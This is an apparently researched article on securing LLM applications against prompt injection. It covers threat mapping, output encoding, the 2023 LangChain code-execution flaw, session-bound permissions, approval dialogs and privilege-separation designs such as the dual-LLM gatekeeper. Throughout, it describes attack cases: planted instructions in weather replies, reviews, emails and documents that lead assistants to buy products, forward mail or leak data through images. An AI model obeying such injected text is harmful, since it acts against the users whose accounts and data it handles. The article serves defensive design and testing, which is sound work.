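A tester with just the chat window can see only one place the model's output goes, which is the reply. The output may also go into a database, a log or another model without any sign of it on the screen. The tester can try inputs and watch for effects, but someone then has to read a lot of generated text to work out what happened.

Brauchler says full documentation saves more money when testing AI systems than when testing ordinary ones, or buys wider coverage for the same money. He considers descriptions of the systems that feed the model and those that use its output most important. He also asks for the data formats those systems expect, the environment's settings, the model's initial instructions and how the application assembles the model's input. With this information, a tester could fill in much of a source and sink matrix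 before running anything.

The architect he wants testers to interview can help them judge attacks that have worked in academic settings but are hard to reproduce in a commercial product. Trail of Bits talks to its clients at length to bring out assumptions that nobody has written down. For example, the developers of the database assistant assumed that a model can't leak anything if it can only read and replies only to an administrator.

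Attackers don't get the diagrams, so testers with full documentation can show that a route exists but not how long an outsider would need to find it. A company that wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack in progress needs a different exercise. The difference in access matters less when the goal is to find design flaws, because secrecy is a weak defence. Brauchler notes that many applications run on models anyone can download, so an attacker who guesses the settings can practise on a private copy without alerting the company.

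Documentation can be wrong, so testers must check the map against the running system. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide, recommends testing several of the connections separately from the model. Testers put a document through the same intake process as real ones and confirm that a search retrieves it. They query the search index directly with different users' credentials to check that each user gets only permitted material. They also send tool calls straight to the component that is supposed to check them. If that component approves a forbidden call, it isn't enforcing the boundary shown on the map, regardless of how the model behaves.

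### What a map leaves out

The most dangerous omission from the map is a source that nobody mentioned. Suppose an engineer connects customer support tickets to an assistant's search index and doesn't update the diagram. The map still shows the model reading only staff documents, but any customer can now supply text to it. The application still lets the model act with staff privileges. Testers using the narrow version of MATA would skip this model, while those using the wide version would at least have marked what an attacker could do by controlling it.

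OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to list every route by which documents enter a system and to report each untested route as a finding in its own right. This is useful because a client may otherwise assume that a data source is safe if the report doesn't mention it, but it doesn't help with sources that nobody has identified.

A map also goes out of date as the application changes. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) warns clients that a threat model covers only the risks present at the time of the assessment. It tells them to update the threat model when a change adds a component, a trust zone, a new kind of user or a connection across a boundary, and suggests requiring the update before significant changes are merged into the product's code. In an AI application, adding a tool or a collection of documents would call for an update, though a developer might see either as a minor settings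 change.

Even an accurate, current map describes only the intended design. Trail of Bits gives the example of a trust zone that depends on network rules. Someone has to confirm that the network enforces those rules.

The hardest part is finding out who could have written each passage. The least-trusted-input rule depends on this information, but companies' records often don't include it. For example, a wiki page may include a paragraph that an employee pasted from a customer's email. Underhill (2026), in *RSAC 2026*, reports after an interview with Brauchler that tracing every piece of data to its exact origin may not be feasible. Brauchler's answer, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, is that developers need to know only how far to trust the data for the purpose at hand.

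That lowers the burden, but somebody still has to assign the level. If the company can't rule out that an outsider wrote a passage, the cautious choice is to label it untrusted. Where wikis, tickets and shared folders mix text from staff and customers, that label could cover most of what an assistant reads.

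## What may the model's output be allowed to do?

Even if a company has to treat most of what its assistant reads as untrusted, its developers can limit what the assistant's output can do. The output takes effect through other software that reads it, such as a browser or a database, and through the tools that the model can call.

### When other software reads the output

In his 2024 paper, Brauchler mentions an application that uses a model to produce CSV files, which store a table as plain text with commas between columns. If an attacker gets the model to put a comma in its answer, the program that reads the file may split one value into two columns. The later values in that row then shift along, and part of the attacker's text can end up under the wrong heading. The standard remedy is to put quotation marks around any value that contains a comma. A developer who would do this for a customer's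 address may not think to do it for text from the company's own model.

The comma does harm because the next program gives it a special meaning, and other programs give special meanings to other text. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes generated text that a browser runs as a script, a database runs as a query or an operating system runs as a command. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends. For most destinations, programmers worked out the defence long before language models existed:

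| Where the output goes | What it can become | Ordinary defence |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A script that runs in the reader's browser | Encode it so that the browser displays it as text |
| Database | A query that reads, changes or deletes records | Write the query in advance and let the model supply only values |
| Command line or code interpreter | A program that runs on the company's server | Offer a few specific functions, or isolate the code |
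| File path | A route to a file outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and reject it if it leaves the folder |
| Web request | A request to an address the attacker chose | Fix the permitted destinations in code |

*Trusting AI Output?*, a guide from the login software company Auth0, describes a chatbot that summarises a web page whose author has planted an injection, and returns a summary containing a script. If the application inserts that summary into its own page as HTML, the reader's browser runs the script, which can steal the cookie that keeps the reader logged in. Inserting the summary as plain text prevents this, and the reader only sees some odd-looking code.

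Encoding, of which plain text is one form, keeps the output but stops the next program from treating any of it as special. Validation rejects output that doesn't fit what the developer expected, such as a quantity that isn't a whole number. Validation does little for a summary, since almost any sentence could be legitimate, so the application has to encode it. The right encoding depends on the destination, since text that is safe in a web page can still do damage in a database query. Brauchler insists that ordinary code should do the checking, never another model.

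Many chat products can't show everything as plain text, because their users want links and images. The read-only database assistant in Brauchler's favourite example leaked data through this kind of content. NVIDIA's internal testers recommend loading images only from approved sites and showing users the full address before they follow a link. They also suggest stripping web addresses and formatting from the output and, as a last resort, turning off links and images altogether.

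Auth0 would not let the model write SQL at all. When a manager asks to see the toys on sale, the model returns the name of an approved action and the category "Toys". The application then puts the category into a parameterised query that a developer wrote. If an attacker gets SQL into the category, the database treats it as a category name and finds no matching products.

The manager can now get answers only to the kinds of question a developer foresaw. A product that lets the model write whole queries can't use this defence and has to depend on the database login behind the model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends restricting that login to reading the tables the task needs.

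### The LangChain flaw of 2023

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. In early 2023 it included a component for answering maths questions. A user typed a question in English, the model turned it into a short Python program, and the component ran the program to get the answer.

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* reports that a user could get the model to write a different program, which the component would also run. An attacker could use this to run code on the machine behind the application. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of the flaw, covers versions up to 0.0.131 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

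NVIDIA calls it naive to assume that a prompt about maths would limit the model to writing mathematical code. The design placed the model inside the trust boundary, with the Python interpreter. But the user's text could determine what code the model wrote, so the actual trust boundary was between the model and the interpreter, where there were no safeguards.

NVIDIA found the same pattern in two more LangChain components, one that built web requests and one that wrote database queries. LangChain has since removed all three from its core library, and the model in NVIDIA's tests, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, is from an earlier generation. But the design mistake has persisted, and in a later article drawing on dozens of assessments, NVIDIA ranks running model-written code with too little isolation among its three most significant findings. It recommends that the application work out which action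 the model's output calls for and match that to a fixed set of permitted functions. If a product must run generated code, it should do so in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything else.

Citadelo, a security consultancy, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, the largest drop of any entry. The list ranks risks against one another, so the drop doesn't show that the flaw has become rare. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, which Citadelo attributes to companies moving from chatbots that only answer to agents that use tools. Announcing the list, OWASP (2026) quotes its founder, Steve Wilson, who wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put "enforceable controls" around what it can do.

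### Acting with the user's permissions

A correctly formatted tool call can still request something the user has no right to do. NCC Group gives the example of a web application whose model can delete users. The developers can control that power in two ways.

In the first design, the model's request goes to an internal function that can delete any account. The developers add a check between the model's call and the deletion to confirm that the current user is an administrator. They have to write another check for each dangerous function they add later. If they forget one, nothing appears to be wrong, because the function works whenever an administrator tests it. NCC Group says this approach tends to "fail open", meaning that a mistake leaves the function available to people who shouldn't have it.

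In the second design, the tool sends its request to the same interface that the website's own delete button uses. It includes the current user's session token, which identifies the logged-in user to the server. The interface handles the request as if that user had clicked the button. If a developer forgets to attach the token, the design fails closed, meaning that the server refuses the request because it can't link it to a user. The feature then doesn't work for anyone, so the developer soon discovers the mistake.

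| Situation | Check added after the model's call | User's own session token |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gets the model to request a deletion | The check refuses | The server refuses |
| The same, but a developer forgot the check or the token | The account disappears | The server refuses |
| An administrator requests a deletion, with the same mistake | The deletion works, so nobody notices the mistake | The server refuses, which reveals the mistake |
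| An injection requests a deletion during an administrator's session, with no mistakes | The account disappears | The account disappears |

The second design depends on the checks in the website's own interface. If those are missing, the model can delete accounts, but so can any customer who sends the request directly, and the company has one set of checks to repair instead of two. A developer can also remove the design's protection by giving the tool an account with broad permissions to get rid of an error message. OWASP describes such a tool, which should read only the current user's documents but connects through an account that can open every user's.

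Brauchler's slides describe two forms of this control, pinning and proxying. In pinning, the application's backend attaches the user's authorisation to each tool call. In proxying, the application routes the operation through the user's own session. According to NCC Group, sending the call through the user's browser to the public interface gives the greatest assurance, because the call then goes through every check that a click would. This suits an assistant on a web page better than an agent that works overnight, when the user's browser may be closed. For a tool that connects to another company's service, OWASP recommends using OAuth, which lets users grant a program limited access to their accounts, and granting only the access the tool needs.

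Whichever method the developers choose, they should keep the token out of the context window, because an injection can't get the model to reveal a token it never received. The surrounding code can supply the token instead.

Reading data needs the same treatment as deleting it. NVIDIA often finds that companies copy documents into an assistant's search index without copying the permissions correctly. Sometimes the index collects everything through one account with broad access. In other cases, permission changes reach the index late, so an employee who has lost access to a folder can still get its contents from the assistant.

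At Black Hat in 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented another reason to check authority where an action takes effect. Wysopal's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* describes their work on agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. The software could accept data that looked like a tool call without checking where it came from. In some cases no model had run, so a guardrail on the model would have had nothing to inspect. The companies changed the software to look for evidence that a model, or some other trusted source, had issued the call. If the tool also requires the user's own token, a forged call should be able to do no more than that user could.

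### Leaving the model less to decide

A session token identifies the user, but the model's tool call may still specify the wrong target. NCC Group therefore advises developers to hide tool arguments from the model where they can. If the server looks up the current user's account itself, the tool needs no user ID argument, so an attacker can't supply someone else's ID.

This has limits in the delete-user example. A customer's "delete my account" tool needs no target, but an administrator has to choose whom to delete, and the model may have to pass that choice to the tool. Developers could offer two separate tools and include the one with a target only in administrators' sessions.

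NCC Group also wants ordinary code to do any job with a definite right answer. Its article compares the model to an overconfident intern who can plan a payment but has to ask the company's comptroller to make it. For a calculation, the model would write the formula and a separate program would solve it.

LangChain's maths component divided the work this way but was still dangerous, because it solved the formula with an interpreter for a general-purpose language. A calculator that accepted only numbers and arithmetic could have answered simple sums without being able to open a file. OWASP advises against open-ended tools in general. If an application needs to save a file, its developers should build a tool that saves files, not one that runs any command. Auth0 adds a check inside such a tool. When the model requests a list of files, the tool's code works out which folder the request refers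 to and refuses anything outside the permitted area.

These are familiar programming habits, but some teams don't apply them to models. James Wickett, who runs DryRun Security, told Help Net Security that the hardest part is to stop thinking of the model as the brain and start treating it as "untrusted compute" (*LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*). He said some teams try to correct the model's behaviour with prompts or further training when they should enforce rules in code.

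### When an attacker uses the user's own rights

Google's Android developer guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends per-user permissions so that the model can't do anything its user couldn't. A model with those permissions could still do a good deal of harm, such as emptying the user's bank account or emailing their private files to strangers.

Brauchler's slides include what he calls a disaster application, an assistant that can check the weather, buy products, add friends and delete the user's account. When the user asks about the weather, the weather service answers that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. The assistant can then place the order.

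User-bound permissions don't help here, because the user is allowed to buy books and the session token is valid. Hiding the user ID from the model only ensures that the order is charged to the logged-in user. The order also passes basic validation, because its format is correct and a hundred is a whole number. A limit on quantities would reduce the damage, but an attacker could still sell one unwanted book to each user.

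Cross-site request forgery is a web attack in which a hostile page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The request carries a genuine login, but the visitor never meant to send it. Brauchler's 2024 paper describes a counterpart for models, which he calls cross-plugin request forgery. In his example, a malicious document caused Google's Bard chatbot to display an image whose address carried the user's chat history to an outside site. Bard had a legitimate reason to read the document, and the attacker combined that access with Bard's ability to display images.

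OWASP sets out the choices with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer picks a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages. An incoming email then causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this:

- Use a tool that can only read mail.
- Connect to the mail service with read-only permission.
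- Make the user review each message and press "send".

The first two measures remove a power that the assistant never needed. The mail service itself enforces the read-only permission, so that measure works even if the tool still contains code for sending. Neither measure helps someone who wants an assistant to answer their email. For them, OWASP suggests the "send" button and a limit on how many messages the assistant can send in a given time. The limit would reduce the damage but not prevent it. A read-only assistant also needs the output controls described earlier, because an image in a summary can carry data out of the inbox without the assistant sending any email.

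### Changing the tools when the context changes

A developer can let an assistant keep its tools in general but withdraw them when someone else's text might be influencing it. The application sends the model a list of available tools with each request, so it can change the list each time. NCC Group regards this as a primary defence and criticises the common design in which one model can use every function in every situation.

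Brauchler calls this dynamic capability shifting. His slides use the example of a model that can restart a server, buy a product and summarise a profile. While the context window contains only the developer's own text, the model may do all three, because the developer is allowed to. Once a user's message arrives, the application should stop the model from restarting the server. When the application adds text that other people could have written, it should also stop the model from buying things, leaving only the summary.

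NVIDIA had published much the same rule in 2023. For developers who found this too complicated to work out, NVIDIA also gave a cruder rule that an application should not use any tool that needs authorisation after it has called another tool.

A model can output the name of a function that the application didn't offer, perhaps because the name appears earlier in the conversation or in the attacker's text. Taking a function off the list is therefore not enough, and the code that carries out tool calls has to keep its own record of which functions are currently allowed and reject calls to any others.

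Some applications tie the available functions to the stage of the conversation. Brauchler calls this a state machine and says it has worked in mature products, especially those with many loosely related functions, such as IT support. An assistant might start in general conversation and move to a weather state when the user asks about the weather. In that state it can read forecasts but can't open payroll records.

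The developers then have to control what can move the assistant from one state to another. If a product review could switch it into the purchasing state and cause an order to go through, separating the states would achieve nothing. Brauchler would base the switch on the user's words alone and hide the reviews from the model that makes the decision. Alternatively, a review could trigger the switch, provided that the purchasing state doesn't receive the review's text and can't buy anything until the user gives further input. He admits that state machines can become unwieldy, and that users get frustrated when the current state can't do what they ask, because they can't see how the states connect.

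Withdrawing functions can also annoy users. Suppose the assistant tells a user that it will rain, and the user asks it to buy a raincoat. The assistant can no longer buy anything because the weather service's reply is still in the conversation. The application could clear the conversation, or give weather questions to a separate model whose answers the purchasing model never reads. It could also let the assistant prepare the order and ask the user to confirm it.

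### Confirming the real operation

NCC Group recommends that most applications ask for confirmation before any write operation, meaning one that changes something. An agent that can reset passwords should prepare the reset and wait for the user to approve it through something that doesn't depend on the agent, such as an ordinary button. If the user typed "yes" into the chat, the application would be relying on the model to report their agreement. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool that performs the action, or into the system behind it. A social media assistant could then draft a post, but the posting tool would ask the user before publishing it.

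The wording of an approval request matters as much as the user's chance to approve or refuse it. One of Brauchler's slides shows an assistant asking its user to approve a friend request. The user agrees, and the assistant transfers money. The user reviewed the request, but it didn't describe the transfer.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, studies approval requests from coding agents, which often ask permission by showing a summary they wrote. An attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. Weng borrows a solution from digital signatures and from the devices used to approve cryptocurrency payments. These devices display the transaction itself on their own screens, so a compromised computer can't show the user one payment and send another.

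Weng sets four conditions for asking a user to approve an agent's action. A trusted program outside the agent must produce the description from the real action. The description must include whatever matters for security, such as where data will go. The agent must be unable to draw over the dialog or answer it. The approval must cover only that exact action, so that nothing can replace it after the user clicks. Weng's prototype enforces the last condition by computing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the approved action and blocking any action with a different hash.

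The second condition is difficult for coding agents because the text of the commands they run may not show what the commands will do. When the prototype can't determine what a command will do, it labels the command as uninspectable and prompts the user. Weng tested it on 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, and it let 10% through without a warning. It labelled 87% of 28,798 commands from everyday use as uninspectable. A developer could reduce the interruptions by adding more programs to the prototype's list of trusted programs, but this would also let more misuse through.

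These figures come from the part of the prototype that analyses commands. Weng did not build the parts that force every action through the checker and protect the dialog from the agent, but assumed them. Weng also didn't test whether people understand an accurate description or keep reading the dialogs after the first few dozen.

Confirmation is much easier to get right for a narrow tool than for a command line. A purchase has a product, a quantity, a price and a delivery address. The shop's own code can look up the product's name and price and display them beside a button, without using any text the model wrote. In Brauchler's weather example, the user would see an order for a hundred copies of a book they never asked for.

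## How can an application use untrusted text without letting it steer privileged actions?

A confirmation screen can catch the order for a hundred books just before the shop charges for them. It would be safer to keep the weather service's reply away from any model that can place an order. Brauchler describes three designs for doing this: the gatekeeper, the orchestration tree and the state machine. He thinks the gatekeeper is probably the easiest to build.

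### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper application runs two instances of a language model, each with its own context window. The user-facing instance receives the user's messages and can call sensitive functions, such as one that changes the account. The data-facing instance reads reviews, web pages and other text that outsiders may have written, and cannot call sensitive functions. In the strictest version, it cannot call any functions. Developers can use the same model for both instances because the application decides which text and tools to send with each request.

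Suppose a shopper asks for a summary of a kettle's reviews. The application handles the request like this:

1. The user-facing instance outputs a call to a summary function and names the kettle.
2. Backend code, which is ordinary software, fetches the reviews and sends them to the data-facing instance.
3. The data-facing instance writes the summary.
4. The backend adds the summary to the reply on the shopper's screen.
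5. In the history that it sends to the user-facing instance, the backend puts a fixed placeholder where the summary would go.

A developer could easily leave out the placeholder, because the application would seem to work better if the assistant could discuss the summary with the shopper. But any injection that survived in the summary would then reach the instance with the tools. A gatekeeper therefore has to keep two versions of each conversation, one for the screen and one for that instance.

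With the placeholder, an injection in a review can produce a false summary but can't trigger a purchase. The summary still goes straight to the shopper's browser, so the application needs the usual controls on scripts, links and images. Sending the data-facing instance only the reviews also helps, since it can't leak private information it never received.

The idea is older than Brauchler's 2024 paper. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that has tools and a quarantined model that doesn't, with ordinary software passing material between them.

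### From a weather question to a raincoat

Brauchler's slides apply the split to the assistant that bought the books. The trusted model keeps the tools for buying products, adding friends and deleting the account. The untrusted model gets the tools for checking the weather, retrieving reviews and calling other companies' plug-ins.

| The user's message | What the trusted model sees | What the untrusted model sees | What an outsider can influence |
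|---|---|---|---|
| A question about today's weather | The question, with a marker in place of the forecast | The question and the forecast, which is heavy storms and 72 degrees Fahrenheit | The forecast that the user reads |
| A remark that they need to buy a raincoat | The remark, a marker in place of the reviews, and a product number, coat 33 | The remark and the reviews, one of which praises coat 33 | Which coat the assistant suggests, and the reasons it gives |
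| A request to buy that raincoat | The request and the product number | Nothing new | Nothing new, though an outsider may already have determined which coat it is |

The slides show the context windows for the first two messages. The last row follows from them, because the trusted model needs only the product number to place the order.

If the weather service now adds an instruction to buy a hundred books, the model that reads it has no tool for buying them. The service can still return a false storm forecast, and a user who believes it may buy a coat they don't need.

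A malicious review has more influence. It can get the untrusted model to suggest coat 33, however bad the coat is. When the user then asks for "that raincoat", the trusted model identifies it as coat 33 and prepares the order. The reviewer has chosen what the trusted model will buy without ever giving it an instruction.

The application then asks the user to confirm the purchase. In the slides, the request shows only the product number. Even if the shop adds the coat's real name and price to the request, the user may approve an overpriced coat because the assistant has just told them that everyone loves it.

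The split makes some ordinary conversation awkward. If the user asks why the assistant chose that coat, the trusted model can't answer, because it received only a number. The application has to send the question to the untrusted model, along with enough of the conversation to give it context.

The slides don't specify how much of the conversation the application should pass to the untrusted model. Suppose the user mentioned a medical condition earlier, and the application passes on the whole history. An injection in a review could then get the model to include the condition in a call to an outside plug-in. Brauchler warns that a model with private information, untrusted text and write access is open to data theft, so he allows an untrusted model to receive sensitive information only if it has no write operations. A cautious developer would pass on only what the model needs to answer the question,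 and would give the plug-ins to a separate instance that never sees the private details.

### Passing a number instead of a sentence

A product number such as Coat 33 can pass to the trusted model because it cannot contain an instruction. Brauchler's slides list numbers, selections from a list and non-text objects as suitable for passing between zones. Willison had already made an exception in 2023 for a quarantined model that sorts text into fixed categories.

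In one of Brauchler's examples, an untrusted model reads a product description and suggests how many units the user should buy. If the backend accepts only a whole number from that model, an injection in the description can at worst cause a bad suggestion, which the user can reject before paying. A paragraph of advice could carry the injection to the trusted model.

The backend has to enforce this restriction in code, not with another model. Even if a developer tells the untrusted model to answer with a number, an injection may get it to write a paragraph and label it a number. Code can reject any answer that doesn't convert to an integer within a permitted range. For a product number, it can also check that the product exists. If an answer fails, the code should discard it without quoting it in an error message to the trusted model.

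An attacker may still choose the number, so if the code permits quantities from 1 to 10, the developer should expect 10. If the code permits a list of options, the developer should expect the most harmful one. This matters because Brauchler would even allow a list of suggested function calls. A list that contains "show the returns policy" and "issue a refund" is safe only if the application can tolerate a stranger suggesting a refund.

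*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a general method. The quarantined agent may pass on only integers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. It can combine several of these in a form, but the method limits the length of any list so that an attacker can't spell out a message in a long series of permitted values. The quarantined agent can receive text freely because it has no control over actions.

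Their shopping agent gives each review to the quarantined agent, which returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

Using the median limits the effect of a single attacker. Suppose five reviews of a poor coat receive support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10, where the 10 results from an injection. The mean is 4.4, but the median is 3. An attacker would need to control three of the five reviews to set the median at will, and somebody who could do that would also mislead most human shoppers.

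The shopping agent still has a gap because the privileged agent reads the rest of the product page, including the description, as ordinary text. That is reasonable if the shop writes its own descriptions. In a marketplace where anyone can list a product, the seller is also an outsider, so the application would have to convert the description too.

Converting text into fixed types works best when the useful information is simple. To arrange a meeting, an agent mostly needs to know when the other person is free, so Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined agent return a list of preset time slots. The protected calendar and shopping agents did about as well as the unprotected ones.

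A bug report is much harder to reduce to a form. The quarantined agent reads the report, picks a type of bug from a list and gives the suspicious passages as file and line numbers. Ordinary code turns each file number into a file name. A planner without access to the report then writes three repair plans, and a judge with access to it returns the number of the best one. The privileged agent receives the form and the chosen plan. On 180 real bugs, this design reduced the success rate from 68.3% to 45.0%, a drop the researchers attribute to the loss of the report's explanation. They also needed considerable testing to find a form that worked.

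An attacker who controls the bug report can still point the agent to the wrong file or get the judge to choose the worst plan. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as a different problem from prompt injection. That distinction may not matter much to a developer whose agent repairs the wrong part of a program.

Some designs use short text where numbers would be too limiting. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider a programming agent that needs to use unfamiliar software. A quarantined model converts the software's documentation into a strict technical description, with function names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. This claim is weaker than the one for integers, because 30 characters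 can still hold a few words.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose quarantined model reads both a user's private notes and a stranger's email. The agent sends the stranger a 1 or a 0, depending on the model's answer. Neither digit is private in itself, so a check on the outgoing message finds nothing wrong. But an injection in the email can make the answer depend on the notes, so the digit reveals something about them to the stranger.

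A choice from *n* options can carry up to log₂ *n* bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit, and a choice from a thousand products carries up to about ten. Either is too little to hold an instruction, but even one bit can reveal whether someone has a particular illness. Restricted types therefore keep instructions in untrusted text from reaching the trusted model, but to protect a secret, the developer also has to consider what the quarantined model has read and who can observe the result.

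### Using more than two models

The gatekeeper can put all of an application's untrusted reading in one place, whereas an orchestration tree divides it among several specialised instances, which Brauchler calls leaf nodes. One leaf might interpret weather data and another manage the user's account. A root orchestrator reads the user's request and a list of recently used leaves, then chooses a leaf to do the work. The root never receives the text that a leaf produces.

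This separation prevents an injection in a weather report from altering a summary of reviews or calling another leaf's tools. Each leaf ideally has a single purpose. Brauchler would let one leaf change a user's name, date of birth and profile description, because the same user controls all three, but not if that leaf also reads public text.

Sometimes the root can't choose a leaf without more information. A company might have different leaves for different kinds of product, and the application may need to read a service description to know which leaf to use. Brauchler would have a branch node, which sits between the root and a group of leaves, read the description and choose. If the description contains an injection, the branch may choose the wrong leaf, but it can't use leaves that belong to another branch.

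Text flows down the tree, so a leaf can receive material from the root and its own branch but not from other leaves. Only limited arguments, such as a product number, can go back up to the root. These restrictions get in the way when a user wants to combine results, for example in a packing list based on the weather forecast. Developers can make an exception and pass the forecast to the packing leaf, but they then have to check that an attacker who controls the forecast can't do anything new there. Brauchler warns that such exceptions can become a lasting maintenance burden.

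The root is a single point of failure, like the user-facing instance in a gatekeeper. An attacker who gets text into the root's context window can reach every function the leaves manage.

Untrusted text can steer privileged actions even without a mistake in the backend. Willison points out that his own proposal trusts whatever the user types, so it fails if someone tricks the user into copying text from a web page and pasting it into the chat. An application could ask users to mark pasted text and then treat the marked text as untrusted, but it would have to rely on users to mark it.

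A state machine makes the available functions depend on the stage of the conversation, whereas the tree sends each request to a specialist. The state machine can therefore require steps to happen in a set order, such as choosing a product before entering the purchasing state.

Developers can also stop untrusted text from controlling the moves between states by treating each state as the root of its own orchestration tree, as Brauchler suggests. A purchasing state could then use a leaf to read reviews, and the text of the reviews would not reach the purchasing state.

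He thinks state machines suit products whose users follow predictable paths. People change their minds, so most states need a way back to the start. Developers can add other routes to spare users frustration, but complex state machines are hard to debug.

### Six ways to withhold information

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the six designs that Reversec's programs demonstrate. All six designs follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a consequential action. They differ in what they withhold and from which part of the application.

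| Pattern | Information withheld | Property gained | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The results of an action, from the model that chose it | Text in those results can't affect the model | The model can't interpret the results or act on them |
| Plan-then-execute | Untrusted text, until the model has fixed its list of tool calls | Outside text can't add a tool call | The agent can't change its plan after reading something |
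| Map-reduce | Each document, from the models that process the others | A hostile document can't change how the models process the rest | No model can compare the full documents |
| Dual LLM | Untrusted text, from the model with tools | The text can't instruct that model | That model can't make decisions that require reading the text |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text, from the model that writes a program for the task | Outside text can't rewrite the program | The program can't handle a case its writer didn't foresee |
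| Context minimization | The user's original message, from the model that writes the answer | The user's wording can't directly steer that answer | The answer can't respond to details that the application removed |

An **action selector** uses a model to translate a user's request into an action from a fixed set. For example, if a customer asks about changing their password, the model chooses the action that sends them to the settings page. The application carries out the action and shows the result without sending it back to the model. A user who writes an injection can at most trigger one of the approved actions.

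In Reversec's demonstration, the model can't supply arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow it a little more, such as filling gaps in a prepared database query. The design works well for a help desk with a few common requests. It is much less useful for finding all the tax documents on a computer, because the developers would have to write commands that recognise a tax document without the model's help.

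**Plan-then-execute** lets the model see the results of its actions, but only after it has chosen the full list of actions. Suppose a user wants to email today's schedule to John. Before reading the calendar, the model plans two tool calls, one to read today's entries and one to email John. It then reads the calendar and writes the email. An injection in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't add a call to delete the calendar.

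The protection depends on how much the plan fixes in advance. Reversec's program records John's address in the plan and stops if the model's later output would change it. The plan can't fix the recipients in advance when a user asks the agent to notify their regular collaborators, because the agent has to read the user's email or calendar to identify them. An injection may then influence the list of recipients.

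The plan also gives less protection when the tools are powerful. If an assistant plans only to search for files and move them, an injection might still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Both actions are in the plan, so the rule against new tool calls doesn't stop the theft. The developers would need to set the destination folder in advance as well.

With **code-then-execute**, the model writes a short program instead of a list, before the application reads any untrusted text. The program can include loops and conditions. For the schedule, it might read the calendar, have a second model tidy the text and email the result to John. It could also repeat those steps for every member of a team.

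An injection can't rewrite the program, but it can still corrupt the text the program processes. Reversec's demonstration therefore labels each piece of text with its source and stops if the program tries to give a model text from two untrusted sources at once. This prevents an injection in an email from getting the model to reveal a confidential calendar entry in the same context window. It also stops the agent from summarising two people's emails together, a task many users would want. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses more detailed rules about where each piece of data may go.

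Both designs assume that the model can decide what to do before it sees the untrusted text. This is realistic for sending a schedule, but less so for programming, where an agent runs a test, reads the error and tries something else. For this reason, *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that designs that plan first are less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering.

**Map-reduce** is named after a method for dividing a large calculation among many computers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. It gives each file to a separate model, which returns only true or false to indicate whether the file is an invoice. The agent then collects the files marked true and prepares the email.

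An injection in a malicious file can get that file included, but it can't change the answer for any other file. An attacker could achieve the same thing by writing a convincing fake invoice. But if a model then reads the chosen invoices to write the email, an injection in one of them can influence that model. The application should attach the files without showing the model their contents, or build the email with ordinary code.

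The same design can summarise product reviews by sorting each one into categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". It will miss anything that doesn't fit a category, such as a warning that a kettle leaks after a month. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest first asking a model to propose categories for the type of product, which helps but won't cover every complaint.

Willison proposed the **dual LLM** pattern in 2023, and map-reduce is a special case of it. In his example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs a controller, which is ordinary software, to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. On the privileged model's next instruction, the controller has the quarantined model summarise VAR1 and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2 to the user. It uses both variable names but never receives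 the text they stand for.

Names like these let the privileged model do more than a gatekeeper with a fixed placeholder can. For example, it can have the quarantined model find an email address in a document, store the address as a variable and send a message to it. But if an attacker wrote the document, they may also have chosen the address. The privileged model can't detect that the address belongs to a stranger, because it receives only the variable's name. A developer would need to check the address in code, for example against a list of permitted recipients, or show the user the real address before sending.

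Dongol uses computer-checked proofs to examine a similar problem. An agent gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks it to draft a reply, and sends the reply to the stranger. The quarantined model has no tools, so an injection in the email can't make it send anything. But the injection can make it quote the notes in the draft, and the agent then sends the draft as planned.

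One remedy is to label the notes as private, apply the same label to anything a model produces from them, and refuse to send text with that label. Dongol proves that this stops the leak in his example, provided the attacker can't see the contents of refused messages. It also blocks every honest reply, because the quarantined model received the notes each time. The honest reply in the example doesn't need the notes, so a developer could instead leave them out of the request, but that wouldn't work for someone who wants a reply based on their own records.

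Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He worried that it would make assistants harder to build and worse to use, and that a later feature might accidentally pass untrusted text to the privileged model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also criticises systems with a permanent two-model split for being rigid.

**Context minimization** deals with hostile text from the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to offer a huge discount. A model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The application then removes the message, including the discount instruction, from the context window before a model writes the answer.

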